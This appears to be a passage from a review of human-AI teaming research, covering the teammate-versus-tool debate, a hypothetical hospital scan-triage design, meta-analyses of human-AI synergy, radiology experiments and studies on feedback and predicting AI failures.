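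In 2004, "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" said that no machine "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into a Basic Compact. It suggested that agents might one day join teams as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing nuances. Part of that description is now out of date, because language models can discuss a goal, propose a plan and make sense of a casual remark. Keeping the compact is harder, because although a model can readily promise to report any trouble, Rahman and colleagues found that agents often fail to notice it.

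The National Academies committee accepted in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being good teammates. It judged that a human-AI team would outperform people or AI alone only if the people could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. A NATO working group that the committee cites said that to have control, a person needs freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, and some idea of what will happen next. By this standard, a formal veto doesn't give a supervisor control if there are only three seconds to use it.

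The committee also suggested measuring an *over-promise rate*, the share of relevant situations in which a system does less than people expected. A system's makers could lower the rate by improving the system or by promising less. People trust a plain wristwatch, for example, because it keeps time, even though it can't do what a smartwatch does.

### Designing a team to triage scans

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) set out a way to design teams for human-AI synergy, where people and AI do better together than either could alone. They call this *complementarity*. They divide a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention, plus the rules that coordinate them. They expect the largest gains in complex, uncertain tasks where people and AI make different mistakes. When a task is well defined and highly structured, AI alone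 often does best.

In a hypothetical example of this design, a hospital wants to decide which of its emergency department's head scans a radiologist should read first. The top priority is to find bleeding in the brain quickly. The designers list the subtasks and test the radiologists and the AI system on old scans whose correct readings are known.

| Subtask | Radiologist's error rate | AI system's error rate | Who does it |
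|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting blurred or incomplete scans | 5% | 1% | AI system |
| Finding bleeding, no earlier brain surgery | 10% | 6% | AI system first, then radiologist |
| Finding bleeding after earlier brain surgery | 12% | 35% | Radiologist |
| Judging urgency from the patient's history | 8% | 25% | Radiologist |

The designers measure performance separately for patients with earlier surgery because a single average would have hidden the AI system's weakness with them. For the other patients, they also need to know *which* bleeds the radiologist and the AI system each miss. Out of 1,000 bleeds, the radiologist alone would miss 100 and the AI system 60. If their misses are unrelated, only about six bleeds will be missed by both. If the radiologist also misses all 60 that the AI system misses, adding the radiologist finds no more bleeds.

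Even with unrelated misses, the team can miss as few as six bleeds only if the radiologist always knows when to trust the AI system. The AI system would flag 94 of the 100 bleeds that the radiologist would have missed. If the radiologist wrongly dismisses a quarter of those alerts, the team misses about 24 more bleeds. If the AI system's "clear" result also leads the radiologist to overlook half of the 54 bleeds that only the radiologist would have found, the team misses another 27. Together with the six that both would miss, that makes about 57, barely fewer than the AI system misses alone. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), a commentary that favours AI as an active partner, calls this kind of over-reliance *automation bias* and considers it the biggest risk.

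The hospital next sets the points of handover. Scans from patients with earlier brain surgery go straight to the radiologist. For the rest, the AI system estimates the probability p of bleeding, and the hospital decides how high p must be to justify interrupting the radiologist's other work. If a delay in finding a bleed does 19 times as much harm as a needless interruption, an interruption is worthwhile when

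19 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which means whenever p is above 5 per cent. But just above that threshold, about 19 interruptions in 20 will be false alarms, and the radiologist may begin to ignore them. The hospital may therefore do better with a higher threshold than the calculation suggests. The threshold also depends on useful probabilities, which even the most accurate agent in the Princeton study of reliability didn't provide.

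The last step is to decide who may overrule whom. The AI system may move a scan to the front of the queue without asking, but may not remove one from it. The radiologist can reorder the queue and makes every diagnosis. If the AI system puts the probability of bleeding above 90 per cent but the radiologist sees none, a second radiologist must read the scan before the patient goes home. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, with confidence thresholds for deferring to people and a requirement that two parties agree before critical actions. The AI system is an agent here when it reorders the queue and a tool when it helps with a diagnosis.

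Gonzalez and colleagues advise giving each party the functions it is best suited for. Human-factors researchers call this a "Fitts list" approach, and Bainbridge reported in 1983 that several of them already thought it inadequate. It leaves out how the person and machine will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. The hospital would make this mistake if it stopped at the table. It could protect its radiologists' skills by having them read some scans before they see the AI system's result, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend training people and AI systems together and reviewing the errors of both, so that the hospital can adjust its thresholds.

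The procedure is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gonzalez and colleagues say that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and that measured results for human-AI combinations are mixed. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues reviewed 104 experimental studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026) and concluded that teaming works best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI system and change how much they delegate as the task develops. They did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so their conclusion is better treated as advice to designers than as an established result.

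### The case for powerful tools

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers should drop the team metaphor. He granted that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but asked, in a passage quoted by the National Academies committee, whether designers could deliver one or whether users would be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He preferred the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances" because they make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people remain in control. He also thought these terms would broaden designers' ideas of how a machine can help.

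The committee's own over-promise rate supports his warning. If a hospital introduces its scan software as a new colleague, the staff may expect it to understand a hint or remember yesterday's difficult case. It will disappoint them more often than if the hospital had called it a scan sorter, even though the software is the same. The word may also put people off, as Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026) reports.

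A supertool for scans could use the same detection software as the team in the example. The radiologist would have a viewer that outlines suspicious areas, a slider to adjust its sensitivity, and a button to sort the queue. They would read every scan with its help and never just watch it work. Bainbridge's argument supports this design at least as well as it supports teaming. She described the central paradox as giving operators a task that only someone actively controlling the process can do, and a tool keeps its user in active control. But work slows whenever the software has to wait for its user, which is the pressure Gwern described.

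In *Can AI Make the Team?* (Communications of the ACM), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objects to the word "partner" because he thinks it leads people to treat AI as human. People have to consider a human partner's feelings, he argues, but with AI only the answers matter. Those answers need careful checking, because a system may answer a question superbly and then fail badly when someone rewords it. He adds that a system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, which is a problem for any team that relies on explanations to maintain common ground. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "fluency trap", which raises people's trust without improving their decisions.

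Etzioni believes that people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. He says that it has had too much influence on criminal sentencing, while some doctors discount its advice too heavily. The doctors' mistake complicates his case for calling AI a tool, since a doctor who thinks of it as just a tool may dismiss its advice even more readily.

Present AI systems also lack two things that hold human teams together, shared goals and accountability. A radiologist who misses a bleed may have to explain it to the patient's family and could lose their job. Colleagues rely on the radiologist's word partly because they know this. An AI system faces no such consequences. It also works towards a stated goal, which may be only a stand-in for the real one. If twenty people arrive at the hospital after a train crash, the radiologists will understand that the priorities have changed, but the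 software may keep sorting the queue by the old rule unless someone has planned for such an event or tells it to change.

Gonzalez and colleagues favour teaming but agree that AI can't bear responsibility, and they want people to answer for every consequential decision. They also warn that responsibility can become diffuse when organisations introduce AI without a clear theory of how people will work with it. Describing people and AI as a team could make this worse if the radiologist, the emergency doctor and the hospital's managers each assume that another member has checked the result.

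Coordination may also take more work than it saves. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an irony as a solution that increases the problem, and they apply the idea to human-factors engineering itself and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. A teaming project that adds training, alerts and weekly reviews could easily increase the problem it was meant to solve.

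### Teammates of another species

Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, doesn't think a teammate has to resemble a person. In *Tools or Teammates?*, a professional forum discussion opened by McCarthy (2023), she repeated her suggestion that people might do better to treat machine teammates as "members of another species". She argued that calling a machine a teammate doesn't put it in control or imply that it is like a human. It lets designers draw on research on how to compose, train and measure teams, and a machine designed to work well with people may serve them better.

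The dog analogy partly answers the objection about accountability. Rescue teams include search dogs even though nobody expects a dog to answer for its mistakes. But the analogy requires a person to answer for the machine, as a handler does for a dog. It is weaker on predictability, because handlers learn a dog's habits over years of work together, whereas a developer can change an AI system overnight. Stephen Gilbert, another contributor to the discussion, pointed out that people who use a voice assistant have to update their idea of what it does after such a change. AI systems have also proved more persuasive than champion debaters, so they could argue a person out of a correct decision, which a dog can't do.

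The National Academies committee replied directly to Shneiderman. It agreed that his arguments had merit, but thought that describing what a good teammate would do could give designers a goal to work towards. In its view, team members can back one another up and adapt when conditions change. The committee also noted that more capable technology requires more coordination. For example, a dispatcher has to coordinate with an agent that can cancel a hospital's delivery.

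Michael Rayo, a systems engineer who joined the same forum discussion, argued that "tool" is a dangerous label too, because it hides how such machines affect people's thinking. A machine that interprets data and presents a conclusion can influence what a person looks for and how they understand a problem. For example, the supertool's outline around a suspicious area may draw the radiologist's eye away from a bleed elsewhere on the scan. Shneiderman's side could accept this and design for it, but the machine can influence the user's judgement even when the user makes every decision.

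Christopher Miller, another contributor, argued that machines are worth studying as teammates because users often treat them that way, whatever designers call them. If he hits his thumb with a hammer, he blames himself, but if a computer does something harmful, he is more likely to blame the computer. This observation could equally support Etzioni, who wants to discourage the habit. Whether designers should use the habit or resist it depends on whether it helps people predict what the machine will do.

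### Where the two sides would build different systems

Part of the dispute is only about what "teammate" means. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues reviewed the research in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023) and found no consistent definition of human-AI teaming. Some definitions of a human team require its members to share a sense of "us", which would probably rule out present AI systems. The National Academies committee's definition has no such requirement. People who use different definitions can agree about everything the scan software does and still disagree about whether it is a teammate.

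The views quoted in Communications of the ACM show that whether someone calls AI a teammate or a tool may be a poor guide to the system they want. Karen Panetta, an engineer at Tufts University, called it "essential" for people to partner with AI, but insisted that a human must make diagnoses and decide on treatment. Etzioni wants AI to be a powerful tool whose advice people weigh carefully. The same scan system could satisfy them both. Kartik Talamadupula, whose employer markets software for workforces of people and AI, also favours teaming, but he thinks a true team member needs greater autonomy. The system he wants may therefore differ more from Panetta's than Etzioni's does.

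*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, responds to AI's recent successes and the debate they set off. Its title is a better way to put the question, because a designer can make a system more like a tool or more like a teammate in particular respects.

*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes replacing both words with "sidekick", a character in popular fiction who does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest. A sidekick in the scan department might reject blurred images by itself and fetch a patient's earlier scans before the radiologist needs them. The paper describes applying the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and says that this produced design ideas that earlier approaches could not have produced. That is hard to establish without giving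 the same problems to designers who use another metaphor. Shneiderman had already listed "sidekick" among the appealing images that designers might be unable to deliver.

Other differences would change the software. Tong describes a colleague as something a person interacts with and a tool as an environment a person controls, and calls the choice between them architectural. Treating AI as a colleague leads to conversational agents, while treating it as a tool leads to graphical interfaces. With current models, a hospital could combine the two, for example by letting radiologists sort the queue with a slider and ask about a particular result in words.

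Designers must decide how much initiative to allow an AI teammate. Suppose a radiologist looks at a scan for ten seconds and marks it clear, although the software puts the chance of bleeding at 60 per cent. A tool would display the figure and leave the decision to the radiologist. A system built as a teammate would alert the radiologist, point to the area in question and perhaps hold back the report until the radiologist replied. This could save a patient, but it could also interrupt the radiologist needlessly thirty times a night.

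The two sides would also disagree about adaptation. Klein and colleagues want a teammate to recognise when a person is having trouble, so their system might notice the radiologist slowing down late in a shift and start checking more of the results. A designer of tools would probably keep the software's behaviour the same at all hours, so that the radiologist could learn exactly what to expect. Designers face a similar choice about goals. If the department is short of staff and can't read every urgent scan within its target of 15 minutes, a teammate might propose relaxing the target for the scans least likely to show a bleed, while a tool would keep the target until someone changed the setting.

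The hospital could find out which version is better for patients by testing both, but not by arguing about the nature of teams. It could run both on the same scans, count the missed bleeds and needless interruptions, and then switch the software off for a morning to see how well the radiologists manage without it.

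## Experiments comparing people with AI against either alone

To test whether combining people and AI helps, an experimenter has to measure how well each does alone and how well they do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks for which researchers took all three measurements. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds. The AI system was equally accurate on both tasks, and people who worked with it saw its prediction for each case.

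| Task | People alone | AI system alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Both tasks show human augmentation, because people did better with AI than without it, by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds. Only the bird task shows human-AI synergy, because on the hotel reviews the AI system alone scored four points higher than people using it. An experimenter who hadn't measured the AI system alone would have missed this and reported the hotel reviews as the greater success.

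*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the same point about many published studies. People improved mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by copying its answers. Augmentation is still the right measure where the law or ethics require a person to decide, since AI alone isn't an option. Elsewhere, an organisation also needs to know whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

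### What the pooled experiments found

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as correct diagnoses, essay marks or minutes taken. To pool them, researchers convert each result into a *standardised mean difference*, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, the standardised difference is 5/10, or 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69 per cent of people without it. *Hedges' g* is this measure with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A negative g means that people with AI did worse than whatever they were compared with.

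Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so the pool yielded 370 effect sizes, one per comparison. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later introduced a system that finds new studies and updates the results automatically. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers on generative AI, whereas the earlier experiments had mostly used other kinds.

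| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation: g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy: effect sizes | 370 | 171 |
| Synergy: g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI helped people in both analyses, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The analyses share few studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the loss isn't limited to older systems. Their intervals for synergy overlap widely, so they don't show that the loss is growing. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the update, its synergy estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

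There is much less evidence on synergy than the total of 420 papers suggests. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest in other ways. The comparison also slightly understates synergy when people and AI are about equally good, because the higher of their two scores in a given experiment is probably partly due to luck.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the best predictor of synergy was whether people or AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination on average outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where AI was better, the combination on average did worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI system, which would fit the results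 for hotel reviews and birds.

The update only partly supports this. People with generative AI did much better than people alone when the AI system was stronger than the people, but not when the people were stronger. When people are stronger, augmentation and synergy are equal because both compare the combination with the person alone. The update therefore doesn't clearly reproduce the earlier gain of 0.46, and a firm can't assume that generative AI will make its best staff better.

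Results also varied by type of task. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), and a possible gain on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19). The gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task probably wasn't. In the update, people and AI performed about equally on creation tasks. The larger gains for people were concentrated in decision tasks, where AI was well ahead of them.

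Dividing the work between people and AI, for example by giving them different subtasks, was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) in the update. This fits the advice of Gonzalez and colleagues to give each party the parts it does best. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show an effect. Explanations from the AI system made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with greater augmentation in the update (p = 0.002). People recruited on online work platforms gained less than other participants.

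These patterns are hints about what to test next. Vaccaro and colleagues examined each feature separately, but the experiments that divided the work may also have had better software or more skilled participants. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Anyone who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5 per cent threshold will, on average, find one that seems to matter. More than 90 per cent of the variation in the results came from something other than sampling error, so the averages are a poor guide to what any particular hospital or office should expect. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, possibly because small studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

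AI agents did nearly all the work of the update, including screening 15,495 records, reading the promising papers and extracting the numbers. This adds another possible source of error. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another developer repeat some of the work. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or participant numbers in 30 papers. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small and two models can make the same mistake.

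### Why the pair can do worse than the AI system

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews all the answers, keeps 95 per cent of the right ones and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The review makes 45 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, so the pair scores 88.5 per cent. If the person would have scored 75 per cent alone, the pair does 13.5 points better than the person but 1.5 points worse than the AI system alone.

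In general, if the AI system is right with probability a, and the person keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, then

P(pair is right) = a × k + (1 − a) × c.

The pair beats the AI system only if this is greater than a, which means that

c > a × (1 − k) / (1 − a).

With a at 0.9 and k at 0.95, the person has to correct more than 45 per cent of the wrong answers to add anything. The requirement rises steeply as the AI system improves:

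| AI system's accuracy | Share of its errors a person must correct, if they keep 95% of its right answers |
|---|---|
| 70% | more than 12% |
| 80% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |
| 98% | impossible |

When the AI is 98 per cent accurate, the reviewer changes 49 right answers to wrong ones in every 1,000 and has only 20 wrong answers to correct. Better AI therefore makes synergy harder to achieve unless people also become better at leaving right answers alone. This may be one reason the loss has persisted with generative AI.

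The calculation counts every mistake equally. In the first example, the review would still be worthwhile if each error the person corrected was more than 1.5 times as harmful as each error they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where including a person may be worthwhile if they prevent a few very harmful errors, even if the average score falls.

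In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that synergy depends on the ability of either party to recognise and correct the other's errors. Knowing each party's overall accuracy is not enough. A person who knows only that they are right 75 per cent of the time and the AI system is right 90 per cent of the time should always defer to it, and the pair then scores exactly what the AI system scores alone.

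In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which an AI system's strong advantage over people can make them less likely to correct it. People and AI could still do better together than either alone despite some over-reliance, provided that they made different mistakes. Researchers have paid less attention to the overlap in mistakes than to accuracy, according to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026).

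Checking an answer doesn't always help people see that it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, participants researched its answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy does produce synergy, but the benefit shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

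### Radiologists and chest X-rays

A large experiment with professionals shows how the loss can arise when the person has useful information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw, at random, either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition, but had no access to clinical histories.

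The researchers ran the experiment in three forms. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each of their patients only once. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they could forget the cases. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

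CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of them. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and CheXpert's by 18 per cent, but the radiologists were no more accurate on average and took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

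The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The radiologists did better with the predictions when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. More evidence would never make someone do worse on average if they combined it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the radiologists combined it.

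They used a standard model of how people update their beliefs, which works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI system's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they didn't. For a perfect reasoner, b and d would both equal 1, and the reasoner would count only what the AI evidence added to their own. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI evidence far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*.

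Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and CheXpert's prediction is four times as likely if the patient has the condition as if they don't. If the prediction is entirely new evidence, the odds should rise to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 30 per cent. But CheXpert's prediction is based on the same X-ray. If it reflects only a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. It still rises to about 30 per cent, because the radiologists in the experiment treated CheXpert's predictions as independent of their own.

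This second mistake explains how AI could make radiologists worse. Giving the AI's prediction too little weight would still have moved them in the right direction, but treating the two opinions as independent can move them in the wrong one. For example, a prediction of 30 per cent may be high for the average patient but low for someone with an obvious shadow on the lung. A radiologist who has seen the shadow should become less concerned after reading the prediction, but one who treats it as independent becomes more concerned. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the opinions as independent pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of assessments. They calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or AI alone, and few to both.

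Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, instead blame CheXpert's makers for designing it to read scans like a radiologist, not to work with one. They argue that a radiologist who disagreed with it could only choose between its reading and their own, while two doctors would have discussed what each had seen. Autor and Manyika overstate the result when they say accuracy declined, but their explanation is plausible. A system that pointed to the shadow on the scan that led to its prediction might help a radiologist avoid counting that shadow twice as evidence. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't include such a system.

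Results also varied among the radiologists, 48 per cent of whom did improve with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) for the finding that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. They caution that their results may not apply to generative AI, which can do more than display a probability.

### Learning, lost skills and long projects

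The radiologists saw 50 practice cases before they started, but they didn't have months of daily use to become familiar with CheXpert. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the experiments in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn. It also found tentative evidence of better results where participants got feedback.

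People's use of AI can change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring but consistent with both explanations.

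Short experiments can't detect a gradual loss of skill either. Autor and Manyika describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. They had little recent practice in doing so and stalled an aircraft that could still fly normally. Such a decline in skill could even make AI look more helpful. If radiologists who scored 75 per cent without AI drop to 65 per cent after years of relying on it, but still score 88.5 per cent with it, measured augmentation rises from 13.5 to 23.5 percentage points.

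Experiments that score one answer at a time may also be a poor guide to long projects, where small differences in accuracy compound. By the compounding formula, an AI system that gets each stage right 90 per cent of the time will complete 59 per cent of five-stage projects. Adding the reviewer from the earlier example, who lowers accuracy at each stage to 88.5 per cent, reduces the completion rate to 54 per cent. If the reviewer corrected 60 per cent of the errors instead of 30, the completion rate would be 64 per cent.

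Real projects also require people to do work that fixed-question tests leave out, such as changing the goal halfway through or noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing. Workplace experiments are more likely to capture this. Some projects may be possible only for people and AI together, but the 2024 analysis excluded all such tasks because there was no solo performance to compare them with.

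## Experiments on team design and on the word "teammate"

In most experiments on people and AI, the AI gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it. Some researchers have changed how the two work together, while others have changed only what people call the AI.

### Judging the same case separately

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist would read a head scan without seeing the AI system's result. If the radiologist and the AI agreed, their answer would stand. If they disagreed, a second radiologist would read the scan, also unaided, and make the final decision.

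Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In four, doctors assessed skin lesions or looked for lesions during colonoscopies. In the others, people judged whether videos, news headlines or hotel reviews were fake, whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset had answers from people working alone and from people who had seen AI advice. For every possible pair of people who had judged the same case alone, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had the advice.

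The tree did better on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the results. The two arrangements can differ only when the person and the AI system disagree, which happened in about a third of cases. In 1,000 cases, the AI system would be right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. At the rates Berger and colleagues report, these would turn out as follows:

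| Who settles the disagreement | Right answers when the AI system is right (210 cases) | Right answers when it is wrong (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, after seeing the AI advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Second person, alone | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| AI system | 210 | 0 | 210 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. When the advice contradicted them, they accepted it 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes to either. The measure of telling apart is

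d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of correct advice people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The pooled rates give −0.41 − (−0.84), or 0.43. Someone who couldn't tell correct advice from wrong would score 0, and someone who accepted 84 per cent of the correct advice and 16 per cent of the wrong would score about 2.

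So people were poor at recognising good advice and reluctant to take any. Which weakness mattered more depended on the task. The AI system was right on 87 per cent of the hotel reviews and people alone on 51 per cent, so people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people scored 88 per cent and the AI system 84 per cent, so people could have done this only by getting much better at recognising bad advice.

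Explanations from the AI system made little difference. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 versions of explained advice, and the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on the hotel reviews, where a second person was barely better than chance and so was no use for breaking ties.

The tree amounts to a majority vote of two people and an AI system, except that nobody collects the third vote if the first two agree. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI system with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. If the AI system is right, the tree fails only when both people are wrong. If the AI system is wrong, the tree succeeds only when both people are right. So

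P(tree is right) = a × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − a) × p².

This is greater than a, the AI system's own accuracy, when

p / (1 − p) > √(a / (1 − a)).

An AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, so the people need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75 per cent. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, they need an accuracy above 87.5 per cent, which is demanding but possible. However, a reviewer who overturns one in 20 of that system's right answers can only make its results worse.

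In practice, mistakes overlap more than they do in the formula. When the AI system was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person was right only 47 per cent of the time, presumably because those cases were hard for everyone. The table shows that letting the AI system settle every disagreement would have produced about as many right answers as the tree. A team design can therefore beat AI advice without achieving human-AI synergy. On some datasets the tree was more accurate than the AI system alone, but on others it only narrowed the gap.

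The tree also has an advantage in this comparison, because it includes a second person's opinion in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while the advised person gets none. A fairer test would give both arrangements the same amount of human time. Nobody ran the tree live in this study. In live use, a radiologist who knows that software is reading the same scan, and that a colleague will settle any dispute, may take less care.

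If a hospital uses it, the second reader's accuracy matters a good deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people gained 17 percentage points over AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke ties, but lost about one point when the tie-breaker was as weak as they were. A hospital could therefore have senior doctors read only the disputed scans.

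The tree lacks almost everything that advocates of teaming ask for. The person and the AI system share no common ground, can't redirect each other and don't communicate, and the benefit comes from their independence. This is evidence against the idea that closer interaction generally gives better decisions, at least for questions with a fixed set of answers. It is weak evidence about work such as writing a program or planning a rescue, where two separate answers would rarely match closely enough to count as agreement.

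### Telling people how they did

People might judge advice better if they found out when it had been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by some of the same researchers, looked for signs of this in the 74 studies behind the 2024 pooled analysis. A typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

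Synergy averaged 0.12 in standardised units with feedback and −0.17 without it. The researchers estimated the difference at 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.69. They calculated a Bayes factor of 2.36, which means that the data were 2.36 times as likely if feedback was related to synergy as if it wasn't. For a reader who started at even odds, this raises the chance of a relationship to about 70 per cent, which is enough to justify running an experiment but not redesigning a hospital's software.

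The evidence for an effect of feedback was stronger in studies where the AI system explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31. With both, it was 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The Bayes factor for feedback in these studies was 21, enough to move a reader from even odds to about 95 per cent. One plausible reason is that people can't tell whether to trust a convincing explanation until they have seen some convincing ones turn out wrong.

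But that result rests on only 24 effect sizes with both features, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. The direction of the result stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each of the features in the original analysis, one at a time. In three studies for which they had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a better AI system only when they had informative signals. Many workplaces provide few such signals. For example, a radiologist may hear about a missed bleed weeks later or never.

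### Predicting when a machine will fail

Anyone supervising an agent has to foresee a failure early enough to step in. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested people's ability to do this with a simple video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags on the moon. After 30 practice rounds, 119 students watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 recorded landing attempts by an AI system and 20 by a person, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers had matched the recordings so that the AI and the person succeeded equally often.

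| Students who knew which pilot was flying | Human pilot | AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings predicted correctly | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| Failed landings predicted correctly | 65.9% | 54.2% |

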